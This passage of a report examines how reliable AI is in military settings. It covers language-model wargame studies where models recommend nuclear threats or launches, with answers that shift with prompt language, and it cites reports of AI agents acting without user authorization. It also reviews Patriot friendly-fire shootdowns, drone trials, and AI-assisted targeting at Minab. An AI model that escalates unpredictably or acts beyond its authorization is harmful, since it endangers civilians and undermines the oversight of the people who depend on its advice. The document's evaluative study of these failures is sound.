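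In the crisis scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear weapons. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers, but nuclear threats were much more common. Nuclear threats and use together accounted for 8 per cent of answers from ERNIE, made by the Chinese company Baidu, and 23 per cent from GLM, another Chinese model.

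The models often gave different answers to the same question.

| Model | Crisis prompts with the same answer in all five runs | Crisis prompts with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72 per cent | 13 per cent |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49 per cent | 17 per cent |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 per cent | 17 per cent |
| GPT-5.2 | 47 per cent | 21 per cent |
| Qwen3-235B | 37 per cent | 27 per cent |
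| Llama 4 Maverick | 36 per cent | 20 per cent |
| GLM-4.7 | 31 per cent | 34 per cent |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25 per cent | 42 per cent |

When asked each of these questions five times, DeepSeek gave answers on both sides of the nuclear threshold for 42 per cent of them. An officer who asked only once would see a single confident recommendation and no sign of this disagreement. The researchers shuffled the options between runs, but the order probably explains only a small part of the disagreement, because the models showed little preference for any position in the crisis questions. The researchers also used a setting that lets a model's answers vary. An army could get the same answer more often by choosing a stricter setting, but this would only hide that the model had nearly given a different one.

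A consistent model is not necessarily cautious. Gemini was the most consistent model in the crisis scenarios and recommended no escalation more often than any other model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

### How often people escalate

Researchers can test whether models escalate more than people do by having both play the same game. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national security experts in a two-move wargame about a conflict between the United States and China. Players could choose from 21 actions, none of them nuclear. The experts and the models agreed on about half of the actions. Differences on the rest depended on the model and on whether the researchers had it simulate a discussion among the players or just state what the team would do.

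Payne says this study found that models were significantly more aggressive than people. The result seems more mixed than that, because one change in the instructions altered how aggressive the models were.

Payne's tournament had no human players, and Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers. Payne points out that the models used nuclear weapons far more readily than governments have since 1945, but this compares players in a game with leaders whose cities could be destroyed. A fairer comparison would have generals and diplomats play Payne's game under his scoring rules. Some of them would probably also use a nuclear weapon on the last turn if it were the only way to avoid losing. Payne adds that 80 years without nuclear use may partly reflect luck, because a crisis that ended in nuclear war might have left nobody to study it.

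The available evidence shows that current models give unstable recommendations, which matters even without a human baseline, but not that they escalate more than people would.

### How much the prompt changes the answer

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested nine models on the final move of a simulated contest between two countries. Each model advised the only country with nuclear weapons. A launch guaranteed victory with no possibility of retaliation, and the prompt did not mention civilians or ethics. Touchent varied whether the country was losing, level or already winning, gave the prompt in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, and ran each combination 30 times.

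When the country was already winning, and so had no need to launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and none in Japanese. Touchent then added a sentence to the English prompt telling the model to write all its analysis in English, and the launch rate rose to 93 per cent. When the sentence asked for the analysis in Japanese instead, the rate was 37 per cent. Thirty runs is a small sample, but a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

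Four other models, including GPT-5.2, launched in at least 83 per cent of runs whatever the language or situation. The two nuclear studies described above also tested GPT-5.2, so its results can be compared across very different tests.

| Test | What the figure counts | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues: advise a country in a crisis | Answers that recommend nuclear use | Under 2 per cent |
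| Payne: games without a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | 17 per cent |
| Payne: games with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | 100 per cent |
| Touchent: final move, with no possible retaliation | English-language runs in which it launched | 100 per cent |

The rows are not directly comparable, because a game contains many choices and Touchent's scenario makes a launch unusually attractive. But they show that a figure for how often GPT-5.2 "goes nuclear" means little without a description of the test.

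Other changes in framing have smaller but still substantial effects. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models in a simulated dispute over the sovereignty of Greenland. They escalated in 10.7 per cent of cases in the basic version and 28.6 per cent when the scenario emphasized coercion. Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that a country's survival was at stake and mentioning a nuclear strike as a possible response. This significantly increased the share of nuclear answers for three of the eight models, by at most 8 percentage points. Changing the country that the models advised had a larger effect. They chose nuclear threats or use in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States.

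Some of this sensitivity is reasonable. Countries have different nuclear doctrines, and a good adviser would take account of them, as some models did when they cited China's policy of never using nuclear weapons first. A deadline can also change what a sensible leader would do. But the language an adviser takes notes in should not decide whether a country launches a nuclear attack. Reliability tests should therefore count a changed answer as a failure only when it results from a difference that should not matter.

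Badly written prompts might explain these results, and a careful professional team could certainly write something better than a one-page board game. But the team would need to know which sentences matter, and it is hard to see how anyone could have predicted that a routine instruction to write out the analysis in English would more than double the launch rate.

### Whether role-play predicts real conduct

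A model that launches missiles in a game may be playing the game as instructed. Touchent presented the scenario as an academic board game because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use. Militaries also want models that can play a ruthless enemy. In NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), ChatGPT acted as Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés in a crisis over a drilling platform near Svalbard, following a detailed prompt on how to make decisions as Russia. Cautious play would have made it a poor opponent, so its moves in that role are weak evidence of what it would recommend to a NATO commander.

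The multiple-choice format can also force a model into an answer it would not otherwise give. Jensen and colleagues reran a sample of their questions with "None of the above" as an extra option. The models chose it in 19 per cent of answers to the crisis questions and 39 per cent of answers to the other questions, usually to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them. Only one of the 40 alternatives the models proposed included a nuclear element. A model that could write freely might therefore qualify its advice more than the main results suggest.

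These objections would be more reassuring if a model could always tell a game from a real operation. Armed forces design exercises to look as real as possible, and a headquarters may use the same software for exercises and operations. If a model were careful only when it believed lives were at stake, it could be careless in a real operation that it mistook for an exercise. This could happen if an officer reused a prompt from an earlier exercise.

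Some evidence also comes from outside role-play. AI developers reported in 2026 that agents had done things their users had not authorized, and one developer withheld a model partly for that reason. These incidents make it harder to dismiss every bad result as role-play, though they did not measure the quality of military advice.

Role-play can show that a failure is possible and suggest what triggers it, but it can't show how often a deployed system will fail. That depends on the requests staff actually make, the documents the model can access, and whether anyone checks its answers. Jensen and colleagues therefore recommend testing each configured system separately.

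### Factual errors in staff work

Most military uses of language models are routine, such as summarizing, writing reports and translating. The main danger in this work is that a model will misstate or invent a fact. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) gave Microsoft Copilot a handbook, a passage from a handbook and a mission report to summarize. They found that it performed well and preserved the essential points, even when they asked for different lengths and formats. When they repeated a conversation about possible military uses on another day, Copilot gave a different list for no apparent reason.

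This informal trial used a model built on GPT-4 Turbo, which is now old, and the researchers did not calculate an error rate. None of the studies of military tasks discussed above measured how often a model adds a false detail to an intelligence summary. ARMOR 2025 comes closest, but it tests recall of rules, not whether a summary is faithful to a document. Civilian benchmarks of factual error are an imperfect substitute. A model that makes mistakes when recalling obscure public facts may do much better when it is given the relevant report, and worse when that report is full of unfamiliar abbreviations.

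Even a low error rate could matter. Suppose a model summarizes intercepted messages and gets one detail in 100 wrong. A brief with 200 details would contain two errors on average, and if the errors were independent, about 87 per cent of such briefs would contain at least one. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the staff do with the brief and whether an officer writing it by hand overnight would make fewer mistakes.

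One of the easiest missing tests to run would measure how accurately language models summarize military reports. An army already has thousands of old reports. It could use a model to summarize a sample of them, then have analysts mark every false statement and omission in those summaries and in summaries written by staff. The Pentagon may already have done this without publishing the results.

### Newer and specially trained models

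ARMOR 2025 offers little evidence that each new generation of models fixes the faults of the last, an improvement that would weaken the case for waiting. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 93.1 per cent and the much older Claude 3 Haiku scored 93.3 per cent, while Gemini 2.5 scored slightly below Gemini 2.0. With 519 questions, differences of a point or two could easily be due to chance. Scores this high also leave little room for improvement, so the test may be too easy to detect progress between generations.

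Models of the same generation can differ greatly. When the country in Touchent's scenario was already winning, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in English-language runs, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent. Opus still launched in 90 per cent of runs when the country was losing. More capable models may well be better advisers, but a buyer would have to test the particular model rather than rely on its release date.

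None of these studies tested a model that a company had adapted for military use, which is perhaps their biggest limitation. Drinkall lists several American projects of this kind, including Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 that Scale AI trained for military planning. Scale AI helped build the nuclear benchmark, but Defense Llama is not among the eight models tested on it. Anthropic's Claude Gov does not appear in these studies either.

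Extra training could help. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) suggests training models on specialist material or having them look up relevant documents before they answer. A model given the rules of engagement should be less likely to make up a rule. But training a model to stop refusing lawful requests might also make it more willing to help with unlawful ones, so testers would need to measure how often it refuses each kind.

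### What advice reveals about weapons

Tests of the advice that language models give are relevant mainly to their use in headquarters. They provide almost no evidence about weapons such as the Harpy, which does not use a language model. A model's repeated threats of nuclear war in a game are no reason to distrust a ship's defensive gun, and Payne's 95 per cent is not an error rate for autonomous weapons.

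The results are more relevant to Amodei's narrower claim that frontier models are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. A drone controlled by a language model would be worrying if it made different decisions about the same scene on different runs, or if a harmless change in its instructions made it more likely to fire. Researchers have found both problems in language models' advice on escalation, so it would be reasonable to look for them in a weapon. But the studies did not include camera footage, moving vehicles or split-second decisions, and they cannot show how often such a drone would attack the wrong target.

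A good result on a language model test also doesn't show that a weapon is reliable, because that requires testing the weapon itself. A model could answer every question in ARMOR 2025 correctly and still fail to recognize a surrendering soldier in a blurred image. Johns and colleagues warn against treating a high score as evidence that a model is ready for autonomous use.

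## The record of autonomous weapons in trials and combat

Weapons that select or track targets have a much longer record than language models, some of it from combat. The best-documented case is the Patriot, an American air defence system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew, but it also intercepted Iraqi missiles very successfully.

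A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and launchers. Its software classifies the objects the radar tracks and displays a symbol for each one. In the Tornado case the crew decided to fire, so the Patriot was not strictly an autonomous weapon, but the crew relied on the software to identify the target.

### How a Patriot shot down a Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, the Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. On the screen of a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles, it appeared as an anti-radiation missile heading straight at them. Such missiles home in on radar emissions, much as the Harpy does. The crew's equipment sent an identification query and received no reply. With about a minute to decide, the crew fired.

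The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British inquiry, which found a long chain of causes, beginning with the classification rules. Programmers had written the rules to cover the many anti-radiation missiles in use worldwide, and they were so broad that a jet coming in to land could match them. The board thought the rules should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

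A signal from the Tornado could still have prevented the attack. Coalition aircraft carried "identification friend or foe" (IFF) equipment, which answers coded radio queries. The battery's encrypted query was working, but the Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power. The ground crew had checked the equipment before take-off, and the cockpit did not warn of every kind of power failure. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery.

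The battery was also isolated because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working without full links to headquarters, not that the machine fired by itself.

The Army had also trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training covered generic threats rather than Iraqi ones and did not focus on spotting false alarms. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

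*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigators blamed the aircraft's IFF equipment for the misidentification and found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures. That is accurate but incomplete, and the British account is more useful to weapon designers, because aircraft equipment sometimes breaks and a safe air defence system has to tolerate that. The Patriot's software apparently applied its rules correctly, but the rules were wrong for Iraq, so a laboratory test of the software might not have revealed the problem.

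### The second shootdown

On 2 April a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White as he flew his F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. Two batteries had each reported an incoming Iraqi missile to a command centre, which ordered the battery that seemed to be under attack to launch status. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* notes that the published summary of the investigation did not explain why the batteries misidentified the jet. Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, reported that the investigators attributed the shootdown to operators at the two batteries, but this does not explain what misled the operators.

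Patriot batteries classify objects by much the same rules, so if one battery mistook a jet for a missile, another could easily do the same. The command centre probably took two reports of the same missile as confirmation, but the second report may have added much less evidence than it seemed to.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged the Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight engagements were clear successes and the ninth a probable one, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths.

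Iraq also fired missiles that Patriots did not engage. A Central Command spokesperson told Arms Control Today that there were six, and that Patriots had held fire because of where the missiles were expected to land (*Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*). The Arms Control Association later noted that the Army's history did not fully explain why the system had not targeted several missiles. Nine successes out of nine is also a small sample. By the same calculation as for failure-free drone flights, we can be 95 per cent confident that the success rate was above about 72 per cent.

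The Patriot's error rate with friendly aircraft looks tiny by comparison. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, and Patriots shot down two aircraft, or roughly one per 20,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board estimated that some 60 Patriot units had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. But as in the example of the rocket launchers, real targets were extremely rare. Patriots engaged nine missiles and the two friendly aircraft, so nearly one in five of the objects they engaged was friendly.

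The board concluded that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for Iraq, where friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. It recommended more operator control, better IFF and safe corridors for returning aircraft. However, a crew that pauses over each symbol could be too slow if 50 real missiles arrive at once. *Patriot Wars*, a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats the shootdowns as a lesson for armed forces adopting more sophisticated autonomous systems.

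People made a similar mistake in the same campaign when the crew of a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery they took for an enemy missile system. One incident is not enough to compare human and machine error rates, but the machine's record should be judged against how people perform in the same conditions rather than against perfection.

### Drones that guide themselves in Ukraine

Many attack drones in Ukraine depend on a pilot who watches video over a radio link. The link often fails in the last few hundred metres, because of jamming or because the drone drops behind trees. Self-guidance lets the drone continue without the link. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, the software finds the same patch of the image in each new frame, and the drone steers to keep that patch in the centre until it hits the vehicle. A drone that does only this is not an autonomous weapon, because a person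 has selected the target.

In a widely quoted 2025 comparison, Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies wrote that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone attacks from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. If that is right, an army that needed about seven drones for each hit would need one or two. But the figures appear to be estimates rather than the results of a controlled trial.

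According to Chomsky, in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, Anduril said that electronic warfare left many drones in Ukraine with effective hit rates of only 10 to 15 per cent. This is roughly consistent with the lower range. Anduril, which sells drones, gave no matching figure for drones that guide themselves, so its figure does not show how much autonomy helps.

Hit rates also depend on which drones are counted. Suppose an army launches 100 drones, loses 50 on the way, and hits a target with 40 of the rest. Its hit rate is 40 per cent of launches or 80 per cent of the drones that reached a target. A comparison that used the first method for ordinary drones and the second for self-guiding ones would show a large improvement even if there were none. Units with the newer equipment may also have better pilots, which would raise their hit rates too.

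A more serious limitation is that a hit rate measures only whether the drone struck what the pilot marked. If the pilot mistakes an ambulance for an army lorry, good self-guidance makes the drone more likely to hit the ambulance, and the strike may count as a success. Measuring the false positive rate would require checking what the drones hit.

Ukraine could probably answer these questions better than any other country. A deputy prime minister said the country had sent a million drones to the front in 2024, according to Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*, so records of 1 per cent of them would cover 10,000 flights. Commanders could isolate the effect of self-guidance by having the same pilots fly with it switched on or off at random. Ukraine's armed forces restrict information about how well weapons work, so good figures may already exist in secret.

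Ukraine's sea drones have effectively neutralized Russia's Black Sea Fleet, but Reuters describes them as primarily remote-controlled, so their success does not establish that autonomous weapons are reliable.

### American trials in 2025

The US Navy wants boats that move in swarms without human command, which is much harder. In May 2025 it tried to launch 30 drone boats that ran Lattice, autonomy software made by Anduril. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* quotes a Wall Street Journal investigation published that November, which found that boats rejected their inputs, automatically idled and became a potential hazard to other vessels. Crews were still towing them to shore at 9 a.m. the next day. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, which summarizes the investigation, reports that more than a dozen boats idled.

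The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but four sailors wrote in a follow-up report that Anduril's representatives had misguided the military. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected the software immediately. The boats had failed to act when ordered, as the D.C. Circuit feared Claude might, although Anduril had no objection to the mission.

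The Journal also reported that an Anduril interceptor, a drone built to bring down other drones, crashed in Oregon in August and started a 22-acre fire.

Other companies' boats had accidents too. In June a boat built by BlackSea, running software from the defence contractor L3Harris, suddenly accelerated while under tow. According to an extract from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a command that disabled a safety lock, and the boat's autonomy mode came on. That mode required the boat to stay 80 metres from every other object, but the boat was tied to the towboat. It swerved from side to side until the towboat capsized and threw the captain into the water, where another crew rescued him. Engineers then added a physical button to block such commands and made the boats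 display their operating mode prominently.

In July, a drone boat stalled off California, and while officials tried to fix a software glitch, another drone boat hit it and vaulted over its deck. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both this collision and an accident in June involved software failures and human error. In November, during Air Force tests in Florida, one Altius drone nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground and another spiralled down.

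Anduril responded to the reports about its products in a blog post. "We do fail … a lot," it wrote, and argued that finding faults is the purpose of testing. It said it runs thousands of tests a year, journalists had picked out a handful of setbacks, and it had fixed the boats' software before testing resumed. In another Altius trial, the company found a software fault that made the launch tube recoil in a way that raised safety concerns. It paused the demonstration, fixed the fault and flew the drone successfully two days later.

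The reply is a good defence of having failures in trials. A boat that stalls off California without explosives aboard does far less harm than one that stalls in a war, and a company that reported no failures might be running easy tests. But the reply doesn't show that the products are reliable. Anduril told Reuters that Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours but didn't give the results, and Reuters could not determine how many test flights had failed. Two crashes might be tolerable for a cheap drone over 2,000 flights but would be alarming over 20. Tests that push a drone to its limits may also produce more failures than ordinary use would.

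The defence also depends on somebody acting on the results. Before the Iraq war, many training exercises had shown that the military's encrypted IFF system performed poorly, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. The sailors' complaint about Anduril's representatives is similarly worrying, because users need accurate information about a system's faults while engineers are still correcting them.

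None of these American failures involved a machine choosing the wrong target. The boats had trouble moving, stopping and obeying commands, and the Altius drones had trouble staying in the air. Manson writes that the creators of Replicator, the Pentagon programme behind the June test, were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed boat. The trials are evidence of immature engineering, which is a good reason not to arm the boats yet, but they provide no false positive rate for target selection.

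American forces have since used drone boats in combat. The newsletter defenseacquisition reported in *Headlines* that in 2026 three Saronic Corsairs hit the port at Iran's Bandar Abbas naval base. A port does not move, so planners can select it in advance, and the strike is therefore better evidence that the boats can reach a place than that they can recognize a target.

### Where autonomy has worked

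The best public evidence for reliable autonomy comes from defence against incoming missiles. A ballistic missile moves unlike almost anything else in the sky, few civilians are usually in the air along its path, and the defending system has to act only briefly. The Pentagon's directive also exempts such defensive systems from senior review if they meet its conditions. But the Patriot shows that a system built for a narrow type of target can still be unreliable if its software defines that target too broadly or many friendly aircraft are flying nearby.

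A drone that follows a vehicle its pilot has marked also has a narrow task, which lasts seconds. The evidence suggests that self-guidance helps the drone hit the vehicle, but how much it helps is uncertain.

The public record contains much less evidence about a weapon that searches a town for an hour and chooses among the vehicles it finds. Such a weapon would have to distinguish an army lorry from a delivery lorry, recognise when soldiers surrender, and still work against an enemy who learns what it looks for. Neither the Patriot's intercepts nor the American boat trials tested these abilities.

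Errors in a town would also be harder to discover. The British inquiry had the Tornado's wreckage, its data recorder and witness statements from both countries, and the RAF knew at once that it had lost an aircraft. If a drone destroys the wrong lorry behind enemy lines, the army that launched it may never find out, so a low number of reported mistakes would be weak evidence that the drone rarely makes them.

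### Why these results say little about language models

In 2003 the Patriot's software classified objects by comparing their flight paths and other characteristics with criteria written by people. When it misclassified the Tornado, investigators could identify the criteria responsible and recommend tighter ones. A language model learns its behaviour from data, accepts almost any text, and may change its answer when someone rewords a question. Investigators could not trace a bad summary to a particular rule in the model. The Patriot's nine successful intercepts are therefore no evidence that a language model would summarize an intercepted message correctly or could safely control a drone.

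The reverse inference is no better, as the tests of military advice suggested, because progress in language models does not make a missile defence radar less likely to misclassify a jet. The Patriot's record therefore neither supports nor refutes Amodei's claim about frontier models.

The inquiries' findings about people and organizations apply more readily to other systems than their findings about software do. The Patriot crew had learned to trust the machine, lacked the information to challenge it, and had about a minute to decide. An officer given a language model's recommendation or a target list compiled by software could easily be in the same position.

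## AI-assisted targeting and human review

People who defend decision-support systems often answer doubts about reliability by pointing out that a person approves every strike. The strength of that answer depends on how many of the system's errors the person catches. An officer checking a computer-generated target list may have more time for each entry than the Patriot crew had for the Tornado, but the list can run to hundreds of entries, and the information that would expose a mistake may be in a file the officer doesn't open.

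### From sensor data to an approved target

The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built and which grew out of a Pentagon programme called Project Maven. It draws on more than 150 kinds of data, according to NDTV's *'Human Pulled The Trigger, Machine Helped'*. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes much of how the system works. Simplified, a target goes through five steps:

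1. The software brings satellite images, radar data, reports from human sources and other intelligence together in one program.
2. Machine vision marks objects that may be of military interest, and existing databases supply sites that analysts identified earlier, sometimes decades ago.
3. A language model scans and summarizes relevant documents.
4. The software suggests targets and helps staff to rank the ways of hitting them, taking account of fuel and munitions.
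5. Analysts, imagery specialists and lawyers check the target, and a commander approves the strike.

An error can enter at any of the first four steps. Reviewers at the fifth step may see only a name, a category and a location, which look equally plausible whether they are right or wrong.

Albergotti's sources said the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. Analysts can list a fixed target, such as a naval base, years before a war, and reviewers look at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for computer vision to compare old and new images of the site.

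Accuracy figures for these tools are rare. In 2024 Bloomberg reported a comparison from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, in which human analysts identified objects such as tanks correctly 84 per cent of the time. Maven managed about 60 per cent, and less than 30 per cent in snow. These figures are too old to describe the current software, and they don't include how often the analysts or Maven marked something that was not a target. The gap may explain why the Army wanted people to check Maven's results. Maven was attractive because it was fast enough to search far more images than the analysts could.

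### Lavender

Israel's Lavender system marks people, rather than places, as targets. In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israel-based outlet, reported, citing anonymous Israeli intelligence officials, that the Israeli army had used it to select suspected militants in Gaza for bombing. An extract published by Longreads (2024) alleges that officers had sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without having to examine the raw intelligence. One source reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure that it was a man, even though the army was said to know that the system made "errors" in roughly 10 per cent of cases.

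In *Israel's lethal AI*, Nover gives the reported number of potential targets as 37,000. If a tenth of those were wrong, Lavender marked about 3,700 people by mistake. Spending 20 seconds on each name would take one officer about 206 hours, or five weeks of full-time work. These figures can't show how many people were wrongfully killed, because 37,000 is the number of people the system marked, not the number the army attacked.

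The 10 per cent is also a share of the people marked, not a false positive rate, which is a share of all the people who are not targets. Gaza had more than two million inhabitants, so 3,700 mistakes would be a false positive rate of about 0.2 per cent. Both figures depend on who counts as a target. According to The Conversation, +972 reported that the army had loosened its criteria to include lower-ranking members, and looser criteria may count some people as correct matches who would otherwise have been errors.

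The reported check seems badly suited to catching the errors, and another 20 seconds of it would hardly have helped. Confirming that a target is male would reveal when the system had marked a woman, but not when it had confused a militant with a male relative or a civil defence worker.

The Israeli military disputed this account. It said it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, and that the system is a database for cross-checking intelligence. It also said analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the definitions in international law. Nover points out that the military did not deny that Lavender exists. The statement about analysts describes a rule, while the allegation is that officers did not follow it properly, so both could be true.

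*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims without access to the military's systems. It still judges that Israel's use of AI in Gaza had more to do with speed than accuracy. The allegations deserve to be taken seriously because several insiders made them, but Elliott (2024) notes in *Expedient or Reckless?* that they concern the initial weeks of the war. The 10 per cent figure should not be treated as a measurement because the army has not published the sample or method behind it.

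### Maven and Claude in the Iran campaign

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, calculate that this was more than twice the pace of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. By 6 April, US forces had hit 13,000 targets.

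The strike rate of one target every 86 seconds does not prove that the targets went unchecked, because the checks took place before the strikes. Berliner Zeitung's *Palantir-KI Maven* reports, citing Bloomberg, that staff reassessed and cleared more than 1,000 possible targets in the days before the war, work for which they would previously have had weeks or months. Maven cut much of the preparation of target lists from hours to minutes. The public figures therefore show that review became faster, but not how long anyone spent on a particular target.

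Accounts of Claude's role in this vary. Albergotti describes it as a tool inside Maven that quickly reads and summarizes documents. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" the first day's targets. Manson and Chang, in *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school*, say that Maven uses Claude and other AI tools to help generate "points of interest". The difference matters because a model that summarizes documents can leave out a warning, and one that ranks targets can also rank a doubtful site too high.

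Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that the military adopted language models much faster than anyone could test them for such work. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a benchmark on which frontier models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. Like other civilian benchmarks of factual error, HalluLens does not measure Claude's error rate in Maven, and no estimate of that rate is public. The most useful figure would be a count of how many of the 13,000 targets were wrong, but that is not public either.

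### What happened at Minab

At least one target on the first day was wrong. Two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, about 120 of them children. President Trump at first blamed Iran. The Pentagon began a full investigation in March but had not released its report or publicly accepted responsibility by late September.

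Most of what is known about the cause comes from officials who spoke anonymously to reporters about that investigation. The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. By 2017 walls separated the school from the base, and it had its own entrances. A commercial satellite image from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and children's play markings.

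NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting, says that some American analysts noticed the changes in 2019. They recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as an IRGC facility. The New York Times reported in June that targeting officials had used seven-year-old images that did not show the school. That is a little puzzling, because the pitch and the new walls were already visible from space by 2019, so the age of the images may be only part of the explanation. CNN reported in July that military systems had warned users that their information on the site was out of date, and that users ignored the warnings.

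The wrong entry went into Maven with other potential targets, and the system recommended the site as a target for the first day. The site then passed several stages of human review. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes the investigation's findings as "a cascade of preventable failures". These included the old intelligence, the rush to finish the target list, heavy reliance on AI, and cuts to civilian-protection units, which never reviewed the site.

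Those cuts came before the war. A Pentagon programme launched in 2022 had called for mapping civilians' locations in real time and analysing the risks before an attack. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration ended it in 2025. Current and former officials told her that its policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the following year. Some of them may be defending their own work, but the programme's methods seem well suited to finding a school beside a base.

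In September, a fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. It found that the school was the intended point of impact, so the missiles worked as designed, as a self-guiding drone does when it hits a vehicle that a pilot has wrongly marked.

### What part AI played

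In March, Albergotti's sources blamed people, saying that analysts had missed changes in the images and had either overlooked public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. By September, officials close to the investigation were also blaming overreliance on AI. These accounts can be reconciled. People made the original error and kept it in the database, and the later reporting concerns why nobody found it when the site came up for review.

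The officials said some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Bloomberg could not establish why they expected this. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If the officials and Palantir are both right, the staff were relying on a check that did not exist. This is a form of automation bias because the staff took the absence of a warning as a reason not to look further, even though Maven may have worked as Palantir intended.

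The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* stresses that the public evidence does not establish that an AI system chose the school by itself. Nobody outside the investigation knows whether Claude processed any document about the site, whether Maven's ranking moved the site onto the first day's list, or whether anyone asked for a computer comparison of the images. It is unclear whether older methods would have spared the school. The database would have been just as wrong, but a slower campaign might have given somebody time to find the 2019 note.

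Amodei told Bloomberg in June that Anthropic could not answer these questions either. He said the company's principle was that "a human makes the final decision" and that he thought the military had followed it. He also said the strike showed why the principle was so important.

Amodei's example weakens his argument. If a person made the final decision at Minab, then the principle was satisfied and the school was destroyed anyway. The strike illustrates that a person's approval adds little when everyone who gives it has the same wrong information. Amodei's other point was stronger. He said that military decision-makers make terrible mistakes even at the best of times, and they did bomb the wrong buildings before they had AI.

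### How well people catch a machine's errors

Experiments on automation bias give some idea of when reviewers accept bad advice. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants could change their answers after receiving advice from either a human analyst or an AI. The researchers varied how trustworthy they said the advice was and asked participants what they knew about AI.

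Participants with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. Giving officers a short introduction to AI could therefore make them worse reviewers than no introduction at all. But the participants were members of the public looking at aircraft, and trained targeting staff might behave differently.

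In a newer experiment, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose with advice from a language model, ChatGPT. All had taken 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Half received sound advice on every case, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. The group given only sound advice scored about 85 per cent, and the other group scored about 73 per cent.

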